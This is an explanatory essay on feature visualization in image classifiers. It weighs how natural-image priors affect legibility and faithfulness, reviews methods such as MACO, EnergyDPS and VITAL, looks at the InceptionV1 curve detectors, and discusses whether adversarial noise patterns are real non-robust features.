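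Mahendran and Vedaldi make the same point about whole networks and use it to address an apparent conflict between two findings. The early layers of a network keep enough information to rebuild a photograph from their activations, which suggests that images with similar activations look similar. Yet Szegedy and colleagues had shown that adding invisible noise to an image can change a network's classification to any category. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that these findings may not conflict, because such noise is very unlikely to occur in a natural image. They also discuss the "fooling" images of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, which a classifier assigns to a chosen category although they look nothing like it. The classifier has no category for "none of these", so it must assign even a patterned square to one of its existing categories. The label "gorilla" for such a square is therefore little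 evidence of how the classifier recognizes gorillas, though Mahendran and Vedaldi still call the result remarkable.

*Feature Visualization* describes the noisy patterns as a kind of cheating, because they activate neurons in ways that "don't occur in real life". Someone who wants to know why a network sorts holiday photographs the way it does can reasonably ignore these patterns. But an attacker can give the network images that no camera would produce, and then it matters that a natural-image prior leaves the network's responses to such images untested.

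### No search is neutral

Leaving out the prior does not give a neutral picture either. Each step of activation maximization goes in the direction with the most gain for a given distance. Somebody has to decide how to measure the distance between two images. Suppose the gradient is $g$, and a step $\delta$ has squared length $\delta^\top M \delta$ for some table of numbers $M$. Among all steps of the same small length, the best one is

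$$\delta \propto M^{-1} g$$

If distance is the sum of squared pixel differences, $M$ is the identity and the best step is the plain gradient. If $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of photographs, the best step is $\Sigma g$, the same step Fourier preconditioning produces. If we instead limit how far any single pixel may move, the best step moves every pixel by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

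For the example unit with equal weights on a coarse and a fine wave, the plain step adds equal amounts of both. When $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, a fine wave counts as 16 times as long as a coarse wave of the same contrast, so the best step adds 16² = 256 times as much of the coarse wave as of the fine one. The Gaussian prior favours the coarse wave by the same factor. *Feature Visualization* shows all three kinds of step for a real network. The limit on single pixels increases high frequencies and the photographic distance reduces them, but all three directions raise the same activation.

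This is a good reply to the claim that the noisy picture is the true one. Ordinary pixel distance is also a choice, and an odd one for images, since it ignores whether a changed pixel still fits its neighbours. But the argument shows only that the picture made without a prior has no special status, not that photographs are a better standard than any other.

### Photographs as a reference

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for choosing photographs. People can interpret photographs without training, and vision models are designed to represent them, so little should be lost in translating a feature back into a photograph.

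Zhou and colleagues compare EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer, an earlier method that searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce strongly activating images. In a rating study with 100 DINOv3 features, DiffExplainer's images activated the features slightly less than those from EnergyDPS, and people rated them much less clear, at 1.95 on average against 2.92. Zhou and colleagues think many features are too fine-grained, or too hard to put into words, for any prompt to capture.

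In another test, Zhou and colleagues steered images towards a feature and a fixed text description at the same time. As they strengthened the text guidance, the score for agreement with the description rose from 4.2 to 40.8. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the images came to show quite different things. They take this as a warning against text guidance, but it applies equally to priors, because a picture can change a great deal while the activation stays almost the same.

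Zhou and colleagues do not equate interpretability with realism, and they would choose another reference where people can't read the raw data. In full-waveform inversion, for example, which reconstructs a structure from the waves that pass through it, they would apply the prior to the reconstructed map of wave speeds rather than the recorded waves. But their mathematics measures interpretability by how little the images depart from the distribution of photographs, so a picture of a feature that looks like nothing in a photograph scores badly even if people could easily learn to read it.

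### From no prior to real photographs

Defenders of priors also have to decide how strongly a prior should push images towards looking like photographs. *Feature Visualization* arranges the options on a spectrum. The spectrum starts with optimization without any prior, which produces adversarial examples, and moves through penalties on fine detail, random shifts and turns, and learned priors to dataset examples.

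Photographs alone mix the cause of an activation with things that merely accompany it, and synthesis can separate the two. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In*, an essay on reverse-engineering vision networks, that a synthetic picture establishes a causal link, since everything in it is there because it made the neuron fire more.

That is strictly true only without a prior. Even the Gaussian prior brings back some of what accompanies the cause in photographs, and a generator can add whole objects that have no effect on the activation. Making the image more like a photograph therefore makes it more relevant to the network's ordinary use, but weaker as evidence of what causes the response.

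Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert prefer the middle of the spectrum for this reason. They made most of their pictures without a generator, because a learned prior may make it unclear which parts of a picture came from the network. They also value synthesis for studying things that are hard to study with a fixed collection of photographs, such as how two neurons work together. For instance, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. But they concede that photographs are more varied and show what activates a neuron weakly as well as strongly. When they forced the optimization to produce varied pictures, it sometimes added unrelated things such as eyes.

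Zhou and colleagues object to dataset examples on statistical grounds. Strong activations are rare, so most of the photographs above a high threshold are only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they compared a strict threshold with their own gradual weighting, $e^{\beta a(x)}$, setting both to an average activation of 7. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the threshold produced a distribution 0.62 from the original, and the gradual weighting produced one 0.51 from it.

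Defenders of natural-image priors disagree about how much to take from natural images. Fel and colleagues also reject generators, and their method, MACO, takes only the average amplitude spectrum from photographs. Görgün and colleagues share the worry about generators, but they think that maximizing the activation is itself a mistake, so they match the activations of real photographs at several layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already noted a drawback of using statistics from several layers, as style-transfer methods do: a picture of a deep feature then also contains information from shallow layers. They preferred a simple penalty that doesn't depend on the network. Zhou and colleagues accept a full diffusion model.

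### What the automatic scores measure

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* on three measures. They made 500 pictures for each of three networks, each picture for a different ImageNet category. Their plausibility score measures how far a picture is from real photographs of its category, using activations inside the network. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of pictures with a set of photographs. For the transferability score, they gave the pictures to six other classifiers and counted how often each named the intended category.

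| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Transferability, average of six classifiers | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO does best on all three scores, by a small margin on FID and a large one on transferability. But a program that returned a random photograph of a gorilla for "gorilla", without using the network at all, would also do very well on all three. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of the comparison because such methods would inevitably win on plausibility and FID. The same reasoning applies, more weakly, to MACO, because it copies its amplitudes from photographs.

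Transferability is harder to dismiss. MACO makes its pictures without using the other classifiers, so when they recognize one, it must contain something that different networks associate with the category. Still, a network may rely on a pattern that no other network uses, and a faithful picture of that pattern would transfer badly and lower the method's score. All three scores also work only for output units, whose intended answer is known beforehand. People most need pictures to understand the units inside a network, which have no such answer.

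Fel and colleagues also found a trade-off between how realistic an image is and how strongly it activates a unit. On FlexiViT, images from the full version of MACO raised the category unit's activation to 5.12 on average. When they removed the transparency map, the random crops and the added noise, the activation rose to 11.7, but the distance from real photographs grew from 572 to 707. They conclude that plausible images don't necessarily maximize the unit, and acknowledge that realistic images may not explain a network well.

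Görgün and colleagues tested whether a network classifies a picture made for a category as that category. ResNet50 did so for only 29% of MACO's pictures and 21% of the Fourier pictures, but for 99.9% of the pictures from their own method, VITAL. Apparently a picture that raises the zebra unit's activation can raise another unit's even more. This is good evidence that maximizing one unit can miss what the network treats as a zebra. It is weaker evidence for VITAL, because VITAL copies the internal activations of zebra photographs, which almost guarantees that the network will classify the result as a zebra.

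They then gave the pictures to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP correctly classified 67% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet50's categories, close to its 69% on real photographs, and 13% of MACO's. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, had a better FID than VITAL on this network (36 against 59), yet CLIP recognized only 30% of its pictures. So even scores for resemblance to photographs can rank the methods differently.

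### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) provides better support, because the researchers checked their feature visualizations with several other methods. They studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Each neuron seemed to detect curves facing in one direction, and together the ten covered nearly every direction. Their feature visualizations always showed curves, even when the researchers pushed the optimization to produce different kinds of picture.

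The researchers then looked at photographs across one neuron's full range of activations. The neuron was active in about 11% of cases. Clear curves at the expected angle activated it most strongly, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned activated it less. Straight lines gave activations near zero, and curves facing the other way inhibited it. Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so someone looking only at photographs might have thought the neuron was a clock detector.

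Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. The researchers attribute much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They found these by tracing the activation back to the previous layer and drawing the result as a feature visualization, so this particular check is not independent of the method it supports.

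The tests with drawings are more convincing, because they need no optimization and no prior. The researchers drew simple curves with every combination of angle and radius, and some of these drawings raised activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, but it grew as they were rounded. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one neuron, its activation fell and that of the neuron for the next angle rose.

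The network's weights fit this account. *Zoom In* shows that the strong positive weights from a simpler curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are arranged along a curve. The next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a replacement network by hand. Its artificial curve neurons responded much like the originals across a range of angles and radii. Even so, *Zoom In* allows that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else that nobody has found.

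The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues call the detectors "fragile and non-robust". The visualizations correctly showed what the neurons usually detect, but they didn't reveal this sensitivity. Visualizations made with a prior can still contain something nobody expected, though. These showed a preference for short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call "combing". They have several possible explanations for it but no favourite.

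Curves are a favourable test, though, because most priors leave long, clean contours intact. The researchers also chose them partly because they are easy to draw. *Zoom In* describes a harder case in the same network, neurons that respond to coarse patterns on one side and fine patterns on the other. A strong penalty on fine detail could have hidden half of that feature. The researchers found these detectors even though nobody had predicted them, and report that all the methods they used on curves would also work here with some changes. But even this pattern is common in photographs, since it occurs wherever a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background.

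Later work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly confirmed the account of the curve detectors but changed part of it. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found some SAE features that matched the known neurons and others that responded to curves at angles between those the neurons covered. Gorton tested the features on drawn curves as well as photographs. A neuron that responded to curves in two very different directions split into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. The double-curve feature shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at a time, which suggests that it was an artifact of the method.

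In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single directions with small blocks of directions, so that one feature can vary in several ways. They found that the curve neurons all read from one continuous family of activations. The pictures had correctly shown what activates each neuron, but they made the neurons look like a set of separate detectors. The test with rotated photographs had hinted more clearly at the continuous structure, because each neuron's response gradually faded as the next neuron's grew.

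## The case that priors add meaning and hide features

Curve detectors are a favourable case for natural-image priors. Critics worry about less convenient features. They argue that a prior can make a meaningless feature look interpretable, so that people name something that isn't there, and that it can also make a real feature uninterpretable or remove it from the image.

Linear units show how a prior can add meaning and how it can hide features. A unit whose weights are random numbers, one for each pixel, detects nothing in particular. Without a prior, its picture is static. The Gaussian prior turns the same weights into soft clouds, and MACO, which fixes the amplitudes at their average in photographs, turns them into a mottled texture. Neither picture contains an object, although a viewer may find a shape in the clouds. But a generator that could draw only faces would produce a face even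 for this unit. The Gaussian prior can also hide a feature, as it does for the earlier unit with equal weights on a coarse and a fine wave, whose fine part almost vanishes.

A single picture can both add meaning and hide a feature. If a unit responds to a fine, regular grating, a generator might draw a striped animal, which adds the animal and obscures the grating. Researchers can test for added meaning by making pictures of units they know to be meaningless, but to find a hidden feature they need a method that doesn't depend on the prior, because the feature may leave no trace in the pictures.

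### Interpretation before anyone looks

In *I know it when I see it*, Offert (2017) argues that visualization both enables and impedes an intuitive understanding of a network, because the network's states go through two rounds of "pre-interpretation" before anyone sees them. First, researchers reduce a high-dimensional space to the two or three dimensions that people can see. Then regularization, a general name for the penalties and constraints that priors impose, replaces meaningless patterns with ones that resemble natural images. Offert calls the internal states of a network "non-concepts". Nothing in the everyday world corresponds to them, so a picture can only describe them in terms of other things.

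Offert's example is a project by Gabriel Goh, who applied the generator method of Nguyen and colleagues to a classifier that Yahoo had built to detect pornography. Goh made images ranging from the most to the least pornographic, and the least pornographic showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Goh thought Yahoo had probably used such landscapes as harmless examples in training. For Offert, the case shows how the absence of pornography, a purely negative concept, had become a positive one with a particular human taste built into it.

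The landscapes may also come from the generator. It can produce only the kinds of scene it learned from, and some of the scenery may be what it tends to produce when the optimization pushes it away from naked bodies. Yahoo released the classifier without its training photographs, so outsiders could not check Goh's explanation against them. Offert recommends showing many images instead of presenting single images as representations of a network's internal states. That would reveal how much the images vary, but it would not remove a bias that the generator gives to all of them.

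Fel and colleagues accept this criticism for generators, where they consider it impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's. They regard random movements and penalties on fine detail as faithful because these depend only on the network under study. Offert's argument applies to these milder methods too, since somebody still has to decide to suppress fine detail.

### Faces without a generator

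If priors supplied all the meaning, pictures made with weak priors would never be legible. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides a useful test of this. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts activity across the human brain from a video model's activations. Earlier researchers had used generators to make images that increase the predicted response of a chosen brain area. Bladon and Bent object that a face in such an image may come from the generator rather than from anything the predictor has learned about faces.

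Bladon and Bent therefore optimized images without a generator, using the same settings for seven brain areas and five random starting points for each. All five images for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, contained features such as eyes, noses or jaw outlines. The images for an area that responds to scenes and buildings contained mostly parallel lines, which they declined to call architecture. So a face can appear without a strong prior, and a mild prior doesn't produce something recognizable for every brain area.

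Bladon and Bent call their approach "prior-free", which is not quite right, because they built each image from waves that repeat at most about 32 times across 256 pixels and added a small penalty on the strength of the waves. They also knew which area they were targeting when they described the images as face-like. People who didn't know might have found the images less face-like.

### Whether legibility always costs faithfulness

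A stricter version of the criticism is that the easier a picture is to read, the less it shows how the network processes images. On this view, only an unconstrained image depends on the network alone. Each constraint the researcher adds to make it easier to read moves it closer to human vision, and a generator limits it to things people already recognize.

Part of this is mathematical. A constraint leaves fewer images to choose from, so the highest activation among them cannot exceed the highest among all images. The test in which MACO's activation on FlexiViT rose from 5.12 to 11.7 gives an idea of how much activation a constraint can take away. Fel and colleagues removed one component at a time, and also tested the older Fourier method with and without its random transformations. The table gives the average activation of the category unit and two measures of distance from real photographs.

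| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, full method | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency map | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, full method | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| Fourier, without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise raises MACO's activation. The fixed amplitudes don't explain the rise, because they stay in place throughout. Fixing the amplitudes may lower activation only slightly, since MACO reaches 11.7 without crops and noise and the Fourier method reaches 12.4 without transformations, though the two methods may differ in other settings too.

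Within each method, activation rises as the pictures become less like photographs, but this pattern doesn't hold between methods. The full version of MACO is closer to photographs than the full Fourier method on both measures, and its activation is also higher. The clarity ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected at similar activations support the same conclusion. For one feature, which seems to respond to wings, their diffusion method had a higher activation than MACO (15.81 against 14.65) and nearly twice the score on an automatic measure of image quality. If activation measures faithfulness, these comparisons are evidence against a strict trade-off.

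A constraint can even make a picture more faithful. Suppose every pixel must have a value between 0 and 1, and a linear unit gives one pixel a weight of 1 and another a weight of 100. The image with the highest activation makes both pixels fully white, which hides the difference between the weights. With a strong enough penalty on squared pixel values, the best image is proportional to the weights, so the second pixel is 100 times as bright as the first. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that regularization could help in this way. Anyone who knows how the Gaussian prior rescales each wave can also undo the rescaling mathematically and recover the weights, but a person looking at the picture can't do this by eye.

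The stricter version therefore claims too much. Legibility can cost faithfulness, and how much it costs depends on the feature and the prior.

### Why a higher activation may not be more faithful

Activation measures only how strongly an image drives the unit, and higher contrast alone can raise it, so the rise from 5.12 to 11.7 doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using MACO. With the crops and noise, an image must also activate the unit in many slightly different versions. An image that reaches 11.7 without them may depend on an exact arrangement of pixels that a small disturbance would destroy, and that arrangement may have little to do with why the unit responds to photographs.

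Bladon and Bent's best greyscale face image raised the predicted activity of the face area to 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. They conclude only that the optimization found a pattern that raises the area's predicted activity more than photographs do, not that the network treats the image as a face in the everyday sense. A colour version reached 0.343, but it had a layer of fine pink and teal texture that they consider adversarial, and they preferred the greyscale image.

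A high activation in one unit also doesn't show how the other units respond. On DenseNet121, another ImageNet classifier, Görgün and colleagues found that the network assigned only 9% of MACO's pictures to the intended category, even fewer than ResNet50 did. Activation is best treated as a minimum requirement. A picture that barely activates a unit is poor evidence of what drives it, but among pictures that activate it well, the one that activates it most may not be the best guide.

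### Choosing what looks good

The mathematics doesn't determine how strong a prior should be, so researchers try several settings and look at the results, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their generator. Bladon and Bent chose the smallest penalty that visibly suppressed fine textures. Even Geirhos and colleagues, who criticize feature visualization, chose when to stop optimizing the pictures in their opening figure by what looked best, after anywhere from 6 to 512 steps. They note that there is no principled way to choose.

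Selection can produce apparent meaning by itself. Suppose that one run in ten makes a meaningless unit look like an object. If a researcher makes 20 independent runs and publishes the best, the chance of having at least one such picture is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Bladon and Bent's main figure partly guards against this. It shows all five images for each brain area and marks the one with the highest activation, regardless of how it looks. But they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their method had ever produced. Readers can discount that image because the caption discloses the replacement, which they could not have detected otherwise.

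Researchers also choose which units to show. Geirhos and colleagues quote Kriegeskorte's 2015 warning that units like those researchers hand-pick "may be the exception rather than the rule". The curve detectors are also hand-picked. Zhou and colleagues did much better by choosing 100 features at random for their ratings, although they drew them from features with high activations.

If researchers keep adjusting the settings until something recognizable appears, the resulting picture is weak evidence about the unit, even though it may be accurate. They could avoid much of this problem by fixing the settings in advance, showing a random sample of units, and applying the same procedure to random directions in the layer.

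### Whether pictures and photographs activate the same units

A picture made to activate a network's "cat" output unit may excite quite different units in earlier layers than a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, using the method from *Feature Visualization* to make ten pictures for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet categories. They ran these pictures and real photographs through the network and recorded the activations in each layer. To compare two images, they ranked each image's activations within a layer and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

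On the scale used for the results, a score of 1 means that a picture and a photograph of its category are as similar as two photographs of the same category, such as two cats. A score of 0 means that they are only as similar as photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane. The pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

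Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns. But the scores stayed low in layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat ought to resemble a cat. The researchers conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". *Probing the Probes* (2025), which is about matching network directions to human concepts, cites the finding to question the usefulness of synthetic images in general. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one method with fairly mild priors, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

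A defender of priors could argue that the pictures may fail because they are still too unlike photographs, and so need a stronger prior. Geirhos and colleagues examined a related explanation, that any unfamiliar image would fail. They took new reference photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same kind of unfamiliar object still produced much more similar activations than a picture and a photograph from the picture's category did.

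This control does not refute the defender's reply, because a photograph of an unfamiliar object still has ordinary edges, colours and textures, while a synthetic picture may not. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures may be further from the training photographs than either collection is. They also point out that real photographs would pass the check by definition. VITAL would probably do well too, since it copies the activations of real photographs.

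A method can pass the check and still add meaning. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs that show every cow on grass, with a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass because it would activate the layers much as a photograph does, and people would call the unit a cow detector. Because a stronger prior can raise the score by adding the content that misleads people, Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient.

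### What the highest activation leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people can build networks that display misleading visualizations. Their theoretical result is more general and doesn't assume that anyone intends to deceive. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the optimization works perfectly and that people receive the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The people must then predict the activation for a new image.

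Guessing the midpoint, $(f_{\max} + f_{\min})/2$, gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the function is a trained neural network. They also prove that no such method can guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

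An image with a single pixel of brightness $x$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, is enough to see why. Consider two possible units:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

As the pixel brightens from black to white, the first unit's activation stays at 0 until mid-grey and then rises to 1, while the second's rises to 1 by mid-grey and stays there. Black gives the lowest activation of both units and white gives the highest, so the same two images describe them equally well. But for a mid-grey pixel the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Other images on the flat stretches tie with black or white, but giving those stretches a very slight slope would remove the ties and change the error only slightly.

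This worst-case result shows that misleading units are possible. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces them, and people can still do better than chance on many real units. The result also applies to photographs, because two units can share the same most activating photographs and respond differently to other images. This is a reason not to treat a peak as a full description of a unit, however legible the picture is. *Probing the Probes* repeats Fong and Vedaldi's advice to show images from different parts of the activation range, which would at least distinguish two such units.

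The theory suggests that units that behave more simply should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could tell strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit, optimized them further, and measured how much the gradient changed direction. Units with smaller changes at the beginning tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. A second measure, based on how far the whole optimization path strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the disagreement between the two measures supports their caution.

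### What a prior leaves out

The MACO and EnergyDPS papers both concede that a natural-image prior can hide what a network relies on. Fel and colleagues specifically mention spurious features, which are patterns that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as a watermark that appears on most photographs of one category.

Fel and colleagues add that pictures revealing such features might score lower on the team's own measures. Clarity ratings have the same weakness if people find unnatural patterns hard to describe. Researchers who choose methods by these scores will tend to choose ones that hide such patterns.

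A prior that suppresses the fine patterns in unconstrained pictures hides little if those patterns are only by-products of the optimization. But some of the patterns may be non-robust features, which help the network classify photographs correctly even though a tiny change to the photograph can reverse them. In that case, the clean picture leaves out part of the reason for the network's answers.

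## Whether the patterns that priors remove are real features

The network's layout puts some of these fine, noisy patterns into the gradient, which supports the view that they are by-products. But in experiments, networks learned to classify photographs from very similar patterns that people can't see, so the patterns may be real features.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say in *Feature Visualization* that they don't fully understand why the patterns form. They think an important part of the cause is strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink an image's representation as it passes through the network.

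A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16-by-16 image in which every pixel is 1 and a 2-by-2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, the blocks it covers don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is then 1 for three pixels in every block and −1 for the fourth, a pattern that repeats every two pixels. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights and have the same gradient, 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a more extreme case in ResNets, where some filters are one pixel wide and move two pixels at a time, so three in four pixels receive no gradient through that layer.

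Max-pooling keeps only the highest activation in each window, so the gradient flows back only to that position. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the window.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect while studying attribution maps, which mark the pixels of a given photograph that most affect the network's answer and are often computed directly from the gradient. In a ResNet50, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer between blocks, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced it. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and because its weights are random, the high frequencies it adds to the gradient can't be learned features.

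Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient. The filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to an image almost as well as the full one, and they conclude that the high frequencies are mostly noise. On ResNet50, filtering also raised the faithfulness score of the simplest maps from 0.18 to 0.28. This score measures how the network's confidence changes as pixels are added or removed in order of their supposed importance. The improvement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the filter that maximized this same score, though on other photographs. A second score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39, which they attribute to its bias towards high frequencies. Also, a pattern that matters little for most small changes to an image can still matter a great deal when someone constructs a change from that pattern.

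Pooling can't account for all the noise in feature visualizations. Fel and colleagues found an excess of high frequencies in pictures from a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling layers, but not in those from VGG, which has several. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, which may leave a grid of their own. But Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped less on a transformer, and they suspect another cause there.

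### Training on labels that look wrong

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case that such patterns are real. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use any signal that helps, whether or not people can see it.

They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to every image. With two categories, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary has changed every image in the worst way allowed:

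$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose a clear feature averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a faint feature averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features separate cats from dogs equally well. But the faint feature is non-robust as well as useful, because an adversary who can shift either feature by 0.2 can move the faint feature's average for cats from 0.1 to −0.1, while the clear feature's average for cats falls only to 0.8.

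To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. Take each training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target category, say "cat".
3. Change the photograph very slightly, by gradient steps, until the network answers "cat".
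4. Label the result "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network did much better than the roughly 10% accuracy it would get by guessing, so the changes in step 3 must have contained useful information rather than meaningless noise. Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories.

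| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Same target for every image in a category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the hardest test. When every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relies on muzzles and ears will call the dogs in the test photographs cats and score below chance. To reach 43.7%, the network must have given considerable weight to the invisible changes, even though the visible features in its training set were consistently paired with the wrong labels.

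The changes in step 3 come from the same kind of gradient ascent that produces a feature visualization without a prior. Ilyas and colleagues write that enforcing priors in explanation methods hides features that are "'meaningful' and predictive to standard models". But their experiment doesn't quite prove this about feature visualizations. It starts from a photograph and permits only a tiny change, whereas activation maximization starts from noise and takes thousands of steps with no such limit. The resulting picture could contain many patterns that aren't real features and that a tiny change couldn't produce.

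### What the replies changed

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the experiment.

Goh tested another explanation, that the invisible changes carry faint traces of visible features. When the target is random, an image's visible features start out unrelated to its label. Pushing a dog towards "cat" may then give it very slightly more of a cat's visible features, and a network might learn from them. Goh found that this contributed a little when the targets were random, but saw no sign of it when each category had a fixed target, so the lower figures in the table are the better evidence.

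Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and searched for changes that would push the target network towards the wrong category while the other ten still gave the right one. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Changes made in the usual way fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran also trained a network on the new examples, with each category always given the same wrong label. The network got 2.5% of ordinary test photographs right and gave 75.9% of them their category's wrong label from training, as a person would expect. With the usual changes, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

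Nakkiran also trained a network that was vulnerable to adversarial changes on data with no non-robust features. The images were all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple rule can classify these images correctly even if an adversary changes every pixel by 0.9. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. But once it had memorized nearly all of its 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image.

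In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also be "bugs", and say they never meant to claim otherwise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit the blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ordinary gradient ascent does not separate these bugs from features, so a picture made without a prior probably contains both.

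Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built CIFAR-10 images that contained mostly non-robust features and trained networks on them using ordinary training with labels and three self-supervised methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image. They scored each result relative to training on normal photographs. In the method where non-robust features did worst, they scored 0.307, against 0.791 for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that serve one kind of training, and that truly useful features should serve many.

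That may be a sensible definition of a useful feature, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a classifier trained with labels. If that classifier relies on a shortcut, an accurate explanation has to include it.

### Real features in unreal combinations

Dividing the patterns into by-products and features may also be too simple. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18 computes its scores for 1,000 categories from 512 numbers, so some overlap is inevitable. Each active feature then slightly raises or lowers the apparent activation of others.

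Suppose that 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.01. A photograph might fully activate ten of them, which adds only 0.1 to the target, and the network can learn to ignore that much. But an adversary who activates all 1,000 at a strength of just 0.1 adds

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1$$

as much as if the target feature itself were fully present. The image that does this would look like noise, because the 1,000 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

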